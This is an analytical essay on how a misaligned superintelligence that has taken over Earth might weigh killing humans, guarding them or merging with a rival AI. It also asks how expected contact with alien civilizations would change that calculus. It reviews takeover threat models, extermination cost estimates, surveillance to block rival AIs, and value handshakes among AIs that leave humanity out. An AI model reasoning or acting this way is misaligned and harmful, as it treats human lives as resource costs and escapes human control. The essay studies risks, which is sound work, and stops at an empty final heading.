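# How expecting to meet alien superintelligences would affect a misaligned AI's treatment of rivals on Earth

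## The choice, and why aliens might matter to it

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms people at practically every kind of thinking, including planning, engineering, persuasion and the design of further AI. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. People who study AI risk worry most about a system that is both, because it could take control of Earth, and having more resources and fewer opponents would probably help it achieve whatever goals it had. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. The definition excludes cases where the AIs gain that power through deals with humans that they then largely keep.

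An AI in that position, indifferent to human welfare, has to decide what to do about humans. It also has to consider the chance that humans or other AIs on Earth will build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Some writers argue that if the AI expects to meet superintelligences built by aliens, it has reasons to behave better on Earth than it otherwise would.

### Why the first superintelligence might fear a second

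*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) gives resources as one of two main reasons why an AI that was indifferent to humans would kill them all. Living things hold energy that the AI could burn to grow sooner, and if it surrounds the sun with collectors, the biosphere freezes even if the AI never touches it. The AI would lose something by working around humans, though probably only a tiny share of what it stands to gain.

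His other reason is that humans, having just shown that they can build a superintelligence, may build another unless something stops them. They might stand no chance against the AI by themselves, but a second superintelligence could be a real problem for it. The AI could protect itself by making all its infrastructure robust to whatever humans come up with next, or by monitoring people closely enough to catch and shut down every attempt to build a rival, while they try to evade the monitoring. Soares thought that taking humans apart for materials was likely to be easier than the first option and much easier than the second.

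A second AI can damage the first even if it is too weak to win, because it can force the first to use resources on defense or give up some territory. If the first AI is indifferent to people and expects to lose more to a rival than it would lose by killing everyone, it kills everyone.

The argument requires one AI to be in charge. A commenter under the post objected that Soares wrote of "the AI" as though a single system ran the world, which the commenter thought unlikely. If several AIs of similar strength exist, each already has rivals, and killing the humans would remove none of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, say it is hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate. They count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies working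 toward the same end would be one AI.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that Soares had misjudged the quantities involved. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, Christiano wrote, but for a very powerful AI the gain from doing so looked negligible. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Soares compared the resources needed to guard humans with those needed to kill them, while Christiano compared them with everything the AI would own. Guarding humans can take many times more resources than killing them and still use almost none of what the AI would own. If so, Christiano argued, even a tiny preference about whether humans live would outweigh the resources saved by killing them. The prospect of meeting aliens is one possible source of such a preference.

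Soares's post also leaves out the option of the AI letting the rival exist and reaching an agreement with it. The post compares killing humans with defending the AI against whatever they build.

### The value handshake

Two superintelligences with different goals can avoid fighting through a value handshake, in which they merge, or bind themselves, to pursue a weighted mix of both their goals. The standard illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. The entry for the term on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, is a one-line definition followed by his passage.

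Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, imagined that humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and that aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet in the middle. War looks bad to both because either could lose everything, and fighting uses up material that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy. A losing superintelligence might also do something catastrophic before it is defeated, such as setting off a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

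Suppose the two AIs agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning. They could divide the territory, but Alexander thought that superintelligences that trusted each other would prefer to rewrite their own programming and become a single successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

Some invented numbers illustrate what merging adds. Suppose the two are disputing a galaxy with 100 star systems, half rich in iron and half in copper. An iron system yields 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, while a copper system yields 1 of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, and the winner would take the rest.

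| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 81 | 54 |
| 60–40 split of each kind of system, no trade | 90 | 60 |
| Merged successor with 60–40 weights | 100 | 100 |

The split beats war because it destroys nothing. The merged successor beats the split because it puts every system to its best use, making paperclips in the iron systems and thumbtacks in the copper ones. Two separate AIs could recover some of this gain by trading after the split. A merged AI doesn't need to trade, and Alexander added that it would also present a united front to any third party.

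If the successor simply adds up paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted by each AI's odds of victory, then 60–40 odds give the result above. At 70–30 odds, though, it does best by making paperclips everywhere, since a copper system is then worth 0.7 as paperclips and 0.6 as thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI would get nothing, when war would have given it about 40 units on average, so it would refuse. The two therefore need to agree both on who would win and on a rule for dividing the gains that each would accept rather than fight.

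Each side must also be sure that the other will keep the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved hard, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Such methods, together with binding commitments and rules for dividing resources, could be called an AI's bargaining machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could use any of it, because people would probably lack the skill to propose a trustworthy mind design of their own or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. An AI could therefore keep all its deals with other AIs while keeping none with humans.

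### Two claims about aliens

Alexander's paperclip AI needs a way to bargain because it meets an alien. This suggests a first way aliens could affect what happens on Earth. An AI that will one day meet alien superintelligences needs bargaining machinery whatever it does at home. It can then use that machinery on an Earth-born rival with little extra effort, so it has less reason to prevent the rival from arising. This spares the AI only the extra work of building the machinery. Any deal would still give the rival a share of the resources, which the AI could have kept by making sure the rival never existed.

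The second claim is about reputation, meaning what others infer about an agent's future conduct from its past conduct. An alien AI that meets Earth's AI has to guess whether Earth's AI will keep its word once it has the upper hand. How Earth's AI treated the weaker beings who made it is some evidence of that. So Earth's AI might want a consistent record of treating others decently. Because it cannot undo killing its makers, it might hold back even if it is very unsure what aliens would think.

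Others have already suggested versions of this idea. A commenter on Soares's post gave uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond as a reason for an AI to leave humans a small share of resources. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reply in the discussion of *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* described such warnings as a way for humans to improve their negotiating position with their own superintelligence, which would be very uncertain about aliens early on.

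Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar claim. They argue that an AI that took things from humans most likely would not worry about other AIs seeing it as a thief, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not look like a thief to his neighbors. They were discussing AIs on Earth, but the objection also applies to aliens. The second claim holds only if some aliens see humans as more like the AI's peers than its livestock, or think that how an AI treats humans tells them something about the AI.

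### Why a living rival and living humans are separate matters

Both claims can serve as arguments that humans would survive, but the first does not mention humans. Sparing humans means leaving them alive, whether or not they are free to build AI. Preventing a rival means ensuring that no second superintelligence arises, which the AI can do by killing humans or by keeping them unable to build one.

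Suppose the paperclip AI controls Earth and finds a team of engineers who have nearly finished an AI that wants thumbtacks. Four outcomes are possible.

| | The thumbtack AI never runs | The thumbtack AI runs and gets a share |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans live** | The paperclip AI takes away the engineers' computers and watches everyone from then on | The two AIs merge, and their successor leaves humans a place to live |
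| **Humans die** | The paperclip AI kills everyone, engineers included | The two AIs merge, and their successor takes the biosphere apart for materials |

Soares argues that a misaligned AI would have reason to kill everyone before the thumbtack AI runs, and he sets aside the option of guarding living humans because of the monitoring it would require. The value handshake shows, at best, that the thumbtack AI might get to run. It leaves open whether humans live, since a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks has no more use for people than the two AIs it came from. Another commenter under Soares's post made this point, writing that several AIs could agree on how to split the universe and the gains from taking the biosphere apart, and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

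The two decisions would also give aliens different evidence. An alien that learned how the paperclip AI dealt with the thumbtack AI would know something about how it treats near-equals who could hurt it, while an alien that learned what happened to the engineers would know how it treats beings who can't. An alien superintelligence that expects to be a near-equal might care about the first and hardly at all about the second.

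### What an estimate has to cover

All of this is reasoning about hypothetical agents. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has tested how one would treat its makers if it expected to meet aliens. Redwood Research warns that the subject of deaths after a takeover is "very speculative". Alexander published his account of the value handshake on April Fools' Day, in an essay that also derives the existence of God. Soares told his critics that he had not thought much about exactly what might happen to humans.

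Still, the two claims are about costs and chances, and a rough guess at each one shows which of them could change the AI's decision. It is simplest to measure every cost as a fraction of the resources that the AI could otherwise control. The estimate then goes in this order:

1. What the AI's options cost if there are no aliens. This takes in the share it would give a rival (*s*), the one-off cost of bargaining machinery (*F*), the cost of one further deal (*v*), the cost of preventing a rival (*w*), the cost of keeping humans alive (*c*), the cost of guarding them (*g*), and the chance that a rival arises despite the guard (*r*).
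2. The chance that the AI ever meets aliens (*p*), and how long it would have to wait. The economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they hold, is one way to get at this.
3. What a meeting would be like, and whether an AI that had shared its resources with a rival would go into it stronger or weaker.
4. How much the AI saves on a deal at home because it needs bargaining machinery for aliens anyway.
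5. The chance that aliens can tell how the AI treated humans and act on it (*o*), and the AI's loss if they hold that treatment against it (*d*).
6. What aliens would pay for humans (*b*), whether living or as stored scans of their brains. Soares himself called the sale of such scans to aliens plausible.
7. Any reasons for sparing humans that would apply even if the AI never met anyone.

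## Set out the options and their costs before aliens are considered

Suppose the AI has just taken control of Earth and expects never to meet aliens. It wants as much matter and energy as it can get, and it doesn't care what happens to people. It is also patient, so it values a galaxy it will reach in five billion years as highly as one it will reach much sooner. It can deal with the prospect of a second superintelligence on Earth in three ways. It can eliminate humans, guard them by keeping them alive but unable to build AI, or let a rival exist and share resources with it.

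| Option | Cost to the AI | What the cost includes |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate humans | *w* | The effort of killing everyone, which prevents a rival |
| Guard humans | *c* + *g* + *r* × *s* | Upkeep, guards, and the chance that a rival slips through times the share it would take |
| Share with a rival | *s* + *F* + *v* | The rival's share, the bargaining machinery, and the deal itself |

Each cost is a fraction of everything the AI could otherwise control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay on how humans might survive without power, uses an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. A cost of one billionth is therefore about four galaxies.

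The upkeep, *c*, covers what humans consume and whatever the AI loses by working around them, including time. The term *r* × *s* is the expected loss from the guard failing. The AI would also have to bargain if the guard failed, but we leave out *F* and *v* here because multiplying them by a tiny *r* makes them too small to matter.

The size of *w* depends on the opponent. Against people who can't hurt the AI, *w* might be close to zero. Once another superintelligence is running, the AI would have to win a war to eliminate it, and *w* could be a large part of what the AI hoped to own.

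### The cost of keeping humans alive

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths after a takeover, thinks that an AI with full power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Its factories might boil the oceans, or it might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He also thinks the AI would lose very little by working around people, mostly through delay.

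Delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach, because the universe is expanding and more galaxies move too far away to reach as time passes. In a reply to a commenter, Greenblatt described how the AI could keep the delay short. It could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people into them, pausing as needed so that environmental damage didn't kill anyone in the meantime, and then finish the expansion. He thought this would probably slow the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually reach.

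A rough check gives a similar answer. If the AI goes on settling new galaxies for ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time. The loss from a month's delay may not be exactly proportional to the delay, but it would have to be over a hundred times larger than this fraction to reach a billionth.

Greenblatt's guesses depend on how much the AI preserves. An upload here is a scan of someone's brain that can run as software.

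| What the AI preserves | Likely delay | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment, by growing in space instead | Under three years, probably under one | Probably under a billionth |
| People, in shelters | Probably under a month | Probably well under a billionth |
| People, as uploads only | Time to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth, possibly less |

One commenter was surprised that uploading people would take only about a thousand times fewer resources than keeping them alive, since the AI could leave scans in storage but would have to support every later generation of living people. Greenblatt replied that long-run upkeep hardly matters. There are so many stars that the AI would lose far less by giving humans a whole star forever than it would from the initial delay. With 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, that would be one star in 400 billion billion.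 He also said that scanning people and sheltering them seemed to cause comparable delays, which is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that uploading would take far fewer resources.

Christiano reached similar numbers in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If AI improved as explosively as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, he thought the delay would be hours or days. Christiano and Greenblatt were both guessing, and Greenblatt called his own notes "pretty low-effort".

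The estimates also assume a patient AI. If the AI discounts the future so steeply that a month's delay loses it much more than a millionth of what it values, a slight wish to keep humans alive won't be enough to save them. Greenblatt pointed out that such an AI is less likely to take over, because it would care less about gains that take time and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

### Whether a billionth is small

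A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about humans with devoting a small share of resources to them. Even if the AI gave up only one galaxy in a billion to preserve Earth, it would lose a hundred billion stars that it could have used for whatever it wanted most. The commenter's analogy was that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

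Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the area around the sun, so an AI that left a gap for it in a shell of solar collectors would lose that fraction of the sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to whoever asks. Another commenter under Greenblatt's notes estimated that, with the matter needed to support one person comfortably, the AI could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers would in 3 billion years.

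Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources, however much that turned out to be. He wasn't assuming the AI would value each extra galaxy less than the last. He agreed that an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them and still kill everyone to gain a galaxy. He also agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using some of it at the start. But humans often have motives of another kind, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

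The first commenter accepted this as a description of humans but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Greenblatt's notes gave a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people after a takeover. In the comments, he later raised his estimate of the chance that more than half of humanity would die this way to about 35%.

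An AI that is completely indifferent to humans lacks even the slight caring that Greenblatt describes. It won't give up four galaxies to keep humans alive if it gains nothing in return, even though four galaxies are a tiny share of the total. But it would give up four galaxies to get ten, so an outside offer, which Greenblatt suggests might come from aliens, could persuade it to keep humans alive.

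### The risk that a rival slips through

An AI that keeps humans alive may lose more to the risk of a rival than to upkeep. Suppose that upkeep (*c*) and guards (*g*) each take a billionth of everything, that a rival has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping past the guards (*r*), and that this rival would end up with a tenth of everything (*s*). The AI then gives up about four galaxies for upkeep and another four for guards. Its expected loss to a rival, *r* × *s*, is one ten-millionth of everything, or about 400 galaxies, which is fifty times the upkeep and guards together. Such an AI should worry much more about whether its guards are good enough than about feeding people.

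Soares and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to guard people, which Soares thought would be much harder than killing them. The guards would also have to succeed for as long as people existed, which could be billions of years, so *r* is the chance that they fail at least once in that time.

Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. If *r* is one in a billion, the average loss to a rival falls to one ten-billionth, a tenth of the upkeep. Another commenter added that several superintelligent police per human would use few resources compared with what the humans themselves consume, since the police would be copies of AI and robots already in use everywhere else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise treats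 security as a modest part of whatever resources the AI sets aside for humans. With the upkeep and the share in this example, the average loss to a rival exceeds the upkeep if *r* is above one in 100 million.

The AI can also lower *r* by choosing how people live. People who roam Earth with factories and laboratories need a lot of watching. People in a shelter without computers need much less, and uploads on the AI's own hardware could do only what the AI let them do. Paused uploads couldn't build anything, but Greenblatt counts people as dead if nobody ever runs their uploads again.

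These figures assume that the AI is already far stronger than humans. Just after a takeover it might not be, and *r* could be one in a thousand. Its expected loss from that risk would then be 400,000 galaxies, and killing people might look worthwhile. Greenblatt agrees that exterminating most people could improve a weak AI's odds of keeping power. But he notes that killing people early can also provoke a stronger response, which would add to *w*, and that an AI may do better by building up its power quietly. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

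### A rival that can fight back

If a second superintelligence is already running, guarding humans comes too late. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war against the thumbtack AI, and the war would destroy a tenth of everything. War would leave the paperclip AI with 54% of the total on average, so *w* is 0.46. A 60–40 split would leave it with 60%, so *s* is 0.40. The split is better for it as long as *F* and *v* total less than 0.06, which is its chance of winning times the fraction the war would destroy.

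The paperclip AI could prefer a deal even with a much weaker rival. If it had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy 1% of everything, it would lose about 2% on average by fighting and 1% by giving the rival a fair share. It would prefer the deal if bargaining used up less than about 1%.

The paperclip AI would be better off if the thumbtack AI never ran. It can stop the project beforehand by taking away the engineers' computers. Once the thumbtack AI is running, the paperclip AI has to fight or share, so *w* jumps from almost nothing to a large fraction of the total. An AI that expects this has a strong reason to act early, even if it would be willing to make a deal with a rival it had failed to stop.

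An AI also gives up more by keeping humans alive when it has a rival that can fight. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days barely affects what the AIs can reach as a group, but it can make one of them lose a much larger share of the total. If sheltering people for a week lowered an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, *c* would be roughly a hundredth, ten million times the billionth in the earlier example. Greenblatt also says that slight caring wouldn't save people in an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate. Replying under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

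If the AIs make a deal, they no longer need to race, so keeping humans alive again takes around a billionth of their resources. But that doesn't give either AI a reason to do it.

### Trading with humans instead of robbing them

The options so far assume that humans have nothing the AI wants apart from the matter and energy they use. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, drops that assumption. In his model, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc, which humans own and produce, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. He works through four situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

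At first, humans can punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity or its access to computers. It trades instead of stealing if it expects them to punish theft, and they will punish theft if doing so would harm them less than putting up with it.

In the next case, the AI is too strong for humans to punish, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. If it steals all the zinc, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, and the AI has less to take later. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc and leaves enough for people to stay.

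If there is only one dominant AI, people have nowhere to flee. The AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people who have lost everything won't produce much more. Suppose stealing all the zinc would bring in 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards, while a tax would bring in 60 every year. The tax brings in 40 less this year but 50 more in every later year. In Thompson's model, the AI chooses the tax if it values next year's income at 44% or more of this year's. He expects a superintelligence to exceed that threshold easily, since it can back itself up and most of its existence lies in the future.

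Last, the AI gets only one chance to deal with humans. People who expect it to rob them produce just enough for themselves, so there is almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If trading is worth 50 to it and ignoring humans is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as waiting for the goods reduces their value by no more than a fifth.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't punish the AI, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

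Of the three options, the model is mainly relevant to guarding humans. A dominant AI that taxes people keeps them alive and powerless, and *c* becomes negative because they produce more than they cost. The model doesn't show whether an AI would allow a rival to arise. In the situation where rivals matter, they already exist.

The model also leaves out the option of killing people and having machines do their work. If machines could mine zinc worth 70 a year after their own costs, the AI would do better with them than with a tax of 60. Thompson answers that even if the AI is better than humans at mining zinc, its time may be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering, so it should leave the mining to people. That might be true while machines are scarce. But in *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could rearrange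 their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones that work without payment.

People who mine and manufacture at full capacity also need tools, energy and some freedom, all of which could help them build an AI. Thompson's model leaves out the resources needed to guard them and the chance that they build a rival anyway. The model fits best in the early years, when the AI still needs human labor.

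Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods. It would have little reason to steal but might still harm people by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to be more careful, which works only if they have something it wants and can't take.

### What an indifferent AI would choose

The examples give these costs when the AI no longer needs human labor. Both columns leave out payments from anyone else.

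| Option | Humans can't threaten the AI | A rival is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the threat (*w*) | Close to 0 | 0.46 |
| Guard humans | About 0.0000001 | Doesn't stop the rival |
| Share with a rival | 0.1, plus bargaining | 0.40, plus bargaining |

If humans can't threaten it, the AI kills them or lets its industry kill them. With these numbers, it keeps about 400 more galaxies on average by not guarding them. With Christiano's lower risk and upkeep of a trillionth, it would keep less than one more galaxy, but it would still kill them because it gets nothing for keeping them alive. It also wouldn't choose to let a rival arise, since it would lose about a million times as much that way as by guarding humans.

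If a rival is already running, the AI makes a deal with it as long as bargaining costs less than 0.06. Whatever results from the deal then has to decide what to do about humans, who can no longer threaten it.

With these numbers, a reward worth 500 galaxies would be enough to make an indifferent AI guard humans instead of killing them. The reward would have to be worth more than 400 million galaxies to make the AI let humans build a rival.

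## Estimate whether and when the AI would meet aliens

Aliens can change what an indifferent AI does on Earth only if the AI expects to meet them. The chance of a meeting is *p*. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so every estimate of *p* has to start from the history of life on Earth, the age of the universe and the lack of any visible sign of aliens.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) models alien expansion with three adjustable numbers. It calls a civilization grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it and, by assumption, prevents others from arising in its space. An AI that takes over Earth and wants every galaxy it can get fits this description. The AI and the aliens it might meet are then both grabby civilizations, and *p* is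 the chance that their territories ever touch.

### Hard steps

The model begins with how long intelligent life takes to appear. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that a planet has to get through several steps before intelligent life appears, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet has. *Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model explained part 1* gives the first self-replicating molecules, the change from simple to complex cells, and multicellular life as possible examples. According to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), Carter estimated that life on Earth had passed at least two such hard steps.

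Suppose a planet needs two hard steps, one after the other, and each takes 100 billion years on average. The chance that both happen in time is about 1 in 800 if the planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, and about 1 in 200 if it stays habitable for 10 billion. Doubling the time multiplies the chance by four, which is two squared. With *n* hard steps, the chance is roughly proportional to the habitable time raised to the power *n*, as long as the chance remains small. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

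On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps, each step takes the same share of the habitable period on average, however difficult it is, and the time left at the end is an equal share too. We can therefore estimate the number of steps from the length of one share. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, and complex life has about 1.1 billion of those left. If 1.1 billion years is one share, there have been about four hard steps. But life appeared only about 400 million years after Earth became habitable, and if that is one share, there have been more than twelve. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 for large regions of space and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

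### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, and some last roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can produce intelligent life, the power law makes them much more likely to do so, and most civilizations should appear in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even when they assume six hard steps and cap habitability at 10 billion years, humans are among the earliest 11% or so.

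Some astronomers explain why humans appeared so early by arguing that planets around small stars are bad places for life, for instance because flares strip their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues think such arguments assume life must follow a path like Earth's. They instead propose a deadline. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe within the next several billion years, any civilization that finds itself in empty space must appear before then. The civilizations that would otherwise have appeared trillions of years from now never appear, so humans are not early compared with the civilizations that exist.

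### Fitting the three numbers

The number of hard steps sets the power. The other two numbers are how often grabby civilizations start and how fast they expand.

To estimate how often grabby civilizations start, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of producing one within about ten million years, and that our place and date are typical of those where such civilizations begin. They can then treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from all the starting dates, even if our descendants stay at home. They compare this to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

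"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how fast grabby civilizations expand from astronomers' failure to see any alien territory. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge altered regions, many of them much wider in the sky than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, their ships arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so almost everyone they haven't yet reached sees no sign of them. The lack of visible territory is strong evidence against speeds below a third of the speed of light, and the paper concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

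They then simulate the universe by placing possible starting points for civilizations at random in a box, giving each a date drawn from the power law, and removing any that an earlier civilization would have reached by then. They rescale the dates so that today's date has a random rank among those that remain. From these simulations, they estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

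Two of their scenarios show how much the date depends on the inputs.

| | Power 6, half the speed of light | Power 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of starting dates, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Middle half of waits before a meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Shortest 1% of waits | Under 19 million years | Under 6 million years |

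The AI is unlikely to find other aliens much sooner, such as a civilization that never left its own planet. With a power of 6, even if each of these quiet civilizations lasts a million years, there would have to be more than ten million of them for every grabby one before we should expect a quiet one to be active in our galaxy now.

The results also change how much territory the AI can expect to own. The loss estimates in the previous section assumed that it could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If neighbors will stop it at 30 million or fewer, it ends up with less than 1% of that, and a delay loses it galaxies because a neighbor reaches them first. The loss is still small, at about a quarter of a billionth of its territory for a month's delay. A month is one part in 12 billion of a billion-year wait, and the fraction of territory lost is about three times that because territory grows with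 the cube of the time available.

### Estimates that leave out hard steps

Hanson and colleagues built on earlier work by the physicist S. Jay Olson, who didn't use hard steps. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018), Olson assumes that civilizations appear on Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. If none of them expanded, they would appear on average 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion years. Humans would then be only slightly early, so explaining their timing wouldn't require a deadline.

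Olson therefore uses the date of humanity's arrival to limit how common expanding civilizations can be. If they were very common, they would have filled the universe long ago, and humans would be implausibly late. His 81 scenarios cover expansion speeds from 10% to 90% of the speed of light, three assumptions about cosmic disasters, and humanity arriving at the average time or one or two standard deviations late. In a typical scenario, one expanding civilization appears every billion years in a sphere 5 billion light-years in radius, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. Olson's method gives much less reason than the deadline argument to think that expanding civilizations exist at all.

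*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses an even simpler model, whose parameters are the rate at which expansions start, their speed, and the earliest date they could start. If expansions could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one per million galaxies would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

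In Kipping's formula, expansions starting at a certain rate would have filled half the universe by now. At ten times that rate they would have filled 99.9% of it, and at a hundredth of that rate, less than 1%. Nobody knows the true rate to within a factor of a billion, so it would be quite a coincidence for it to fall in the narrow range that leaves the universe about half full today, as Hanson and colleagues think it is. Whether that should count against their estimate depends on how to reason from the fact that we exist.

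### Whether humanity is a typical sample

Two rules for this kind of reasoning give different answers. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain one civilization or a thousand. The self-indication assumption gives the crowded universe a thousand times as much weight, because it contains a thousand times as many observers who could be us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both universes contain observers, so the number of observers alone doesn't favor either one. The evidence depends on whether our situation would be typical in each.

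Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) applied both rules to a more detailed model. Under three sets of starting assumptions, it calculated the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilizations.

| Starting assumptions about alien life | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.2% or less | 64–70% |
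| Balanced | 0.2% or less | 85–89% |
| Pessimistic | 0.2% or less | 92–95% |

Using the self-indication rule, Cook is almost certain that the AI would have many grabby neighbors. Using the self-sampling rule, Cook thinks the AI would probably never meet one. The second result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who also implicitly used self-sampling.

Cook traces the disagreement to a possible mistake in how they applied the rule. They counted hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argued that humans are early by comparing us with civilizations on every kind of planet. If they had used only Earth-like planets throughout, humans wouldn't look very early, because star formation is winding down and any life on such planets will have appeared within about 50 billion years. If they had used every kind of planet throughout, our early date would have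 been evidence against there being both many hard steps and long-lived planets.

A deadline could still make that combination plausible, but Cook found that it does so only in a small part of the range of possible assumptions. In one simplified comparison, a universe with about 5,200 grabby civilizations by 20 billion years after the Big Bang fitted our situation ten thousand times worse than a similar universe with probably none. After Hanson replied, Cook agreed that there are other reasons to expect many hard steps, such as how difficult the steps look, and called the original starting assumption naive for ignoring them. Cook still thought combining the two comparisons was an error.

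The self-sampling results depend heavily on whether planets around red dwarfs, the small stars that last longest, can support advanced life. If they certainly can, Cook finds that even self-sampling makes grabby neighbors likely. Another commenter pointed out that a small star's planets may have less energy available for life, or less habitable space, which would offset some of the advantage of the star's longer lifespan. Cook agreed that this weakened the case for many aliens under self-sampling.

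Kipping shows why the self-indication rule favors a half-full universe. If expansions start too rarely, civilizations like ours are presumably rare too, and if they start too often, no empty space is left for us. By a rough calculation, observers like us are most numerous when the universe is about 63% full. The supposed coincidence is therefore what we should expect, but only if we accept the rule.

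### Disputed steps and an empty universe

The hard steps are also in dispute. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes a recent reassessment of the five most popular candidates by Mills and colleagues, who proposed an alternative based on Earth's geological and biological history in which none of the steps needs to be hard. Kipping cites their reassessment as a forceful challenge to the grabby-aliens model, and built a simpler model partly to avoid relying on hard steps.

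If Mills and colleagues are right, humans look less early, which weakens the argument for a deadline. The argument still has some support, because Hanson and colleagues find that humans are in the earliest 1% whatever power their model uses, provided that planets of small stars are as suitable for life as others and can stay habitable for over a trillion years. An easier path to intelligence would also make aliens more common, which could raise *p*, but we would then need to explain why none of them has reached us.

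We may also be alone in the observable universe. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that this is quite plausible because scientists are so uncertain about the biology. Suppose you think it equally likely that civilizations arise in one galaxy in a thousand or in one in a billion billion. The average number of civilizations you expect is enormous, but there is still about a 50% chance that we are alone. Someone who considers only the average will badly overestimate the chance of a meeting.

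### Quiet expansion

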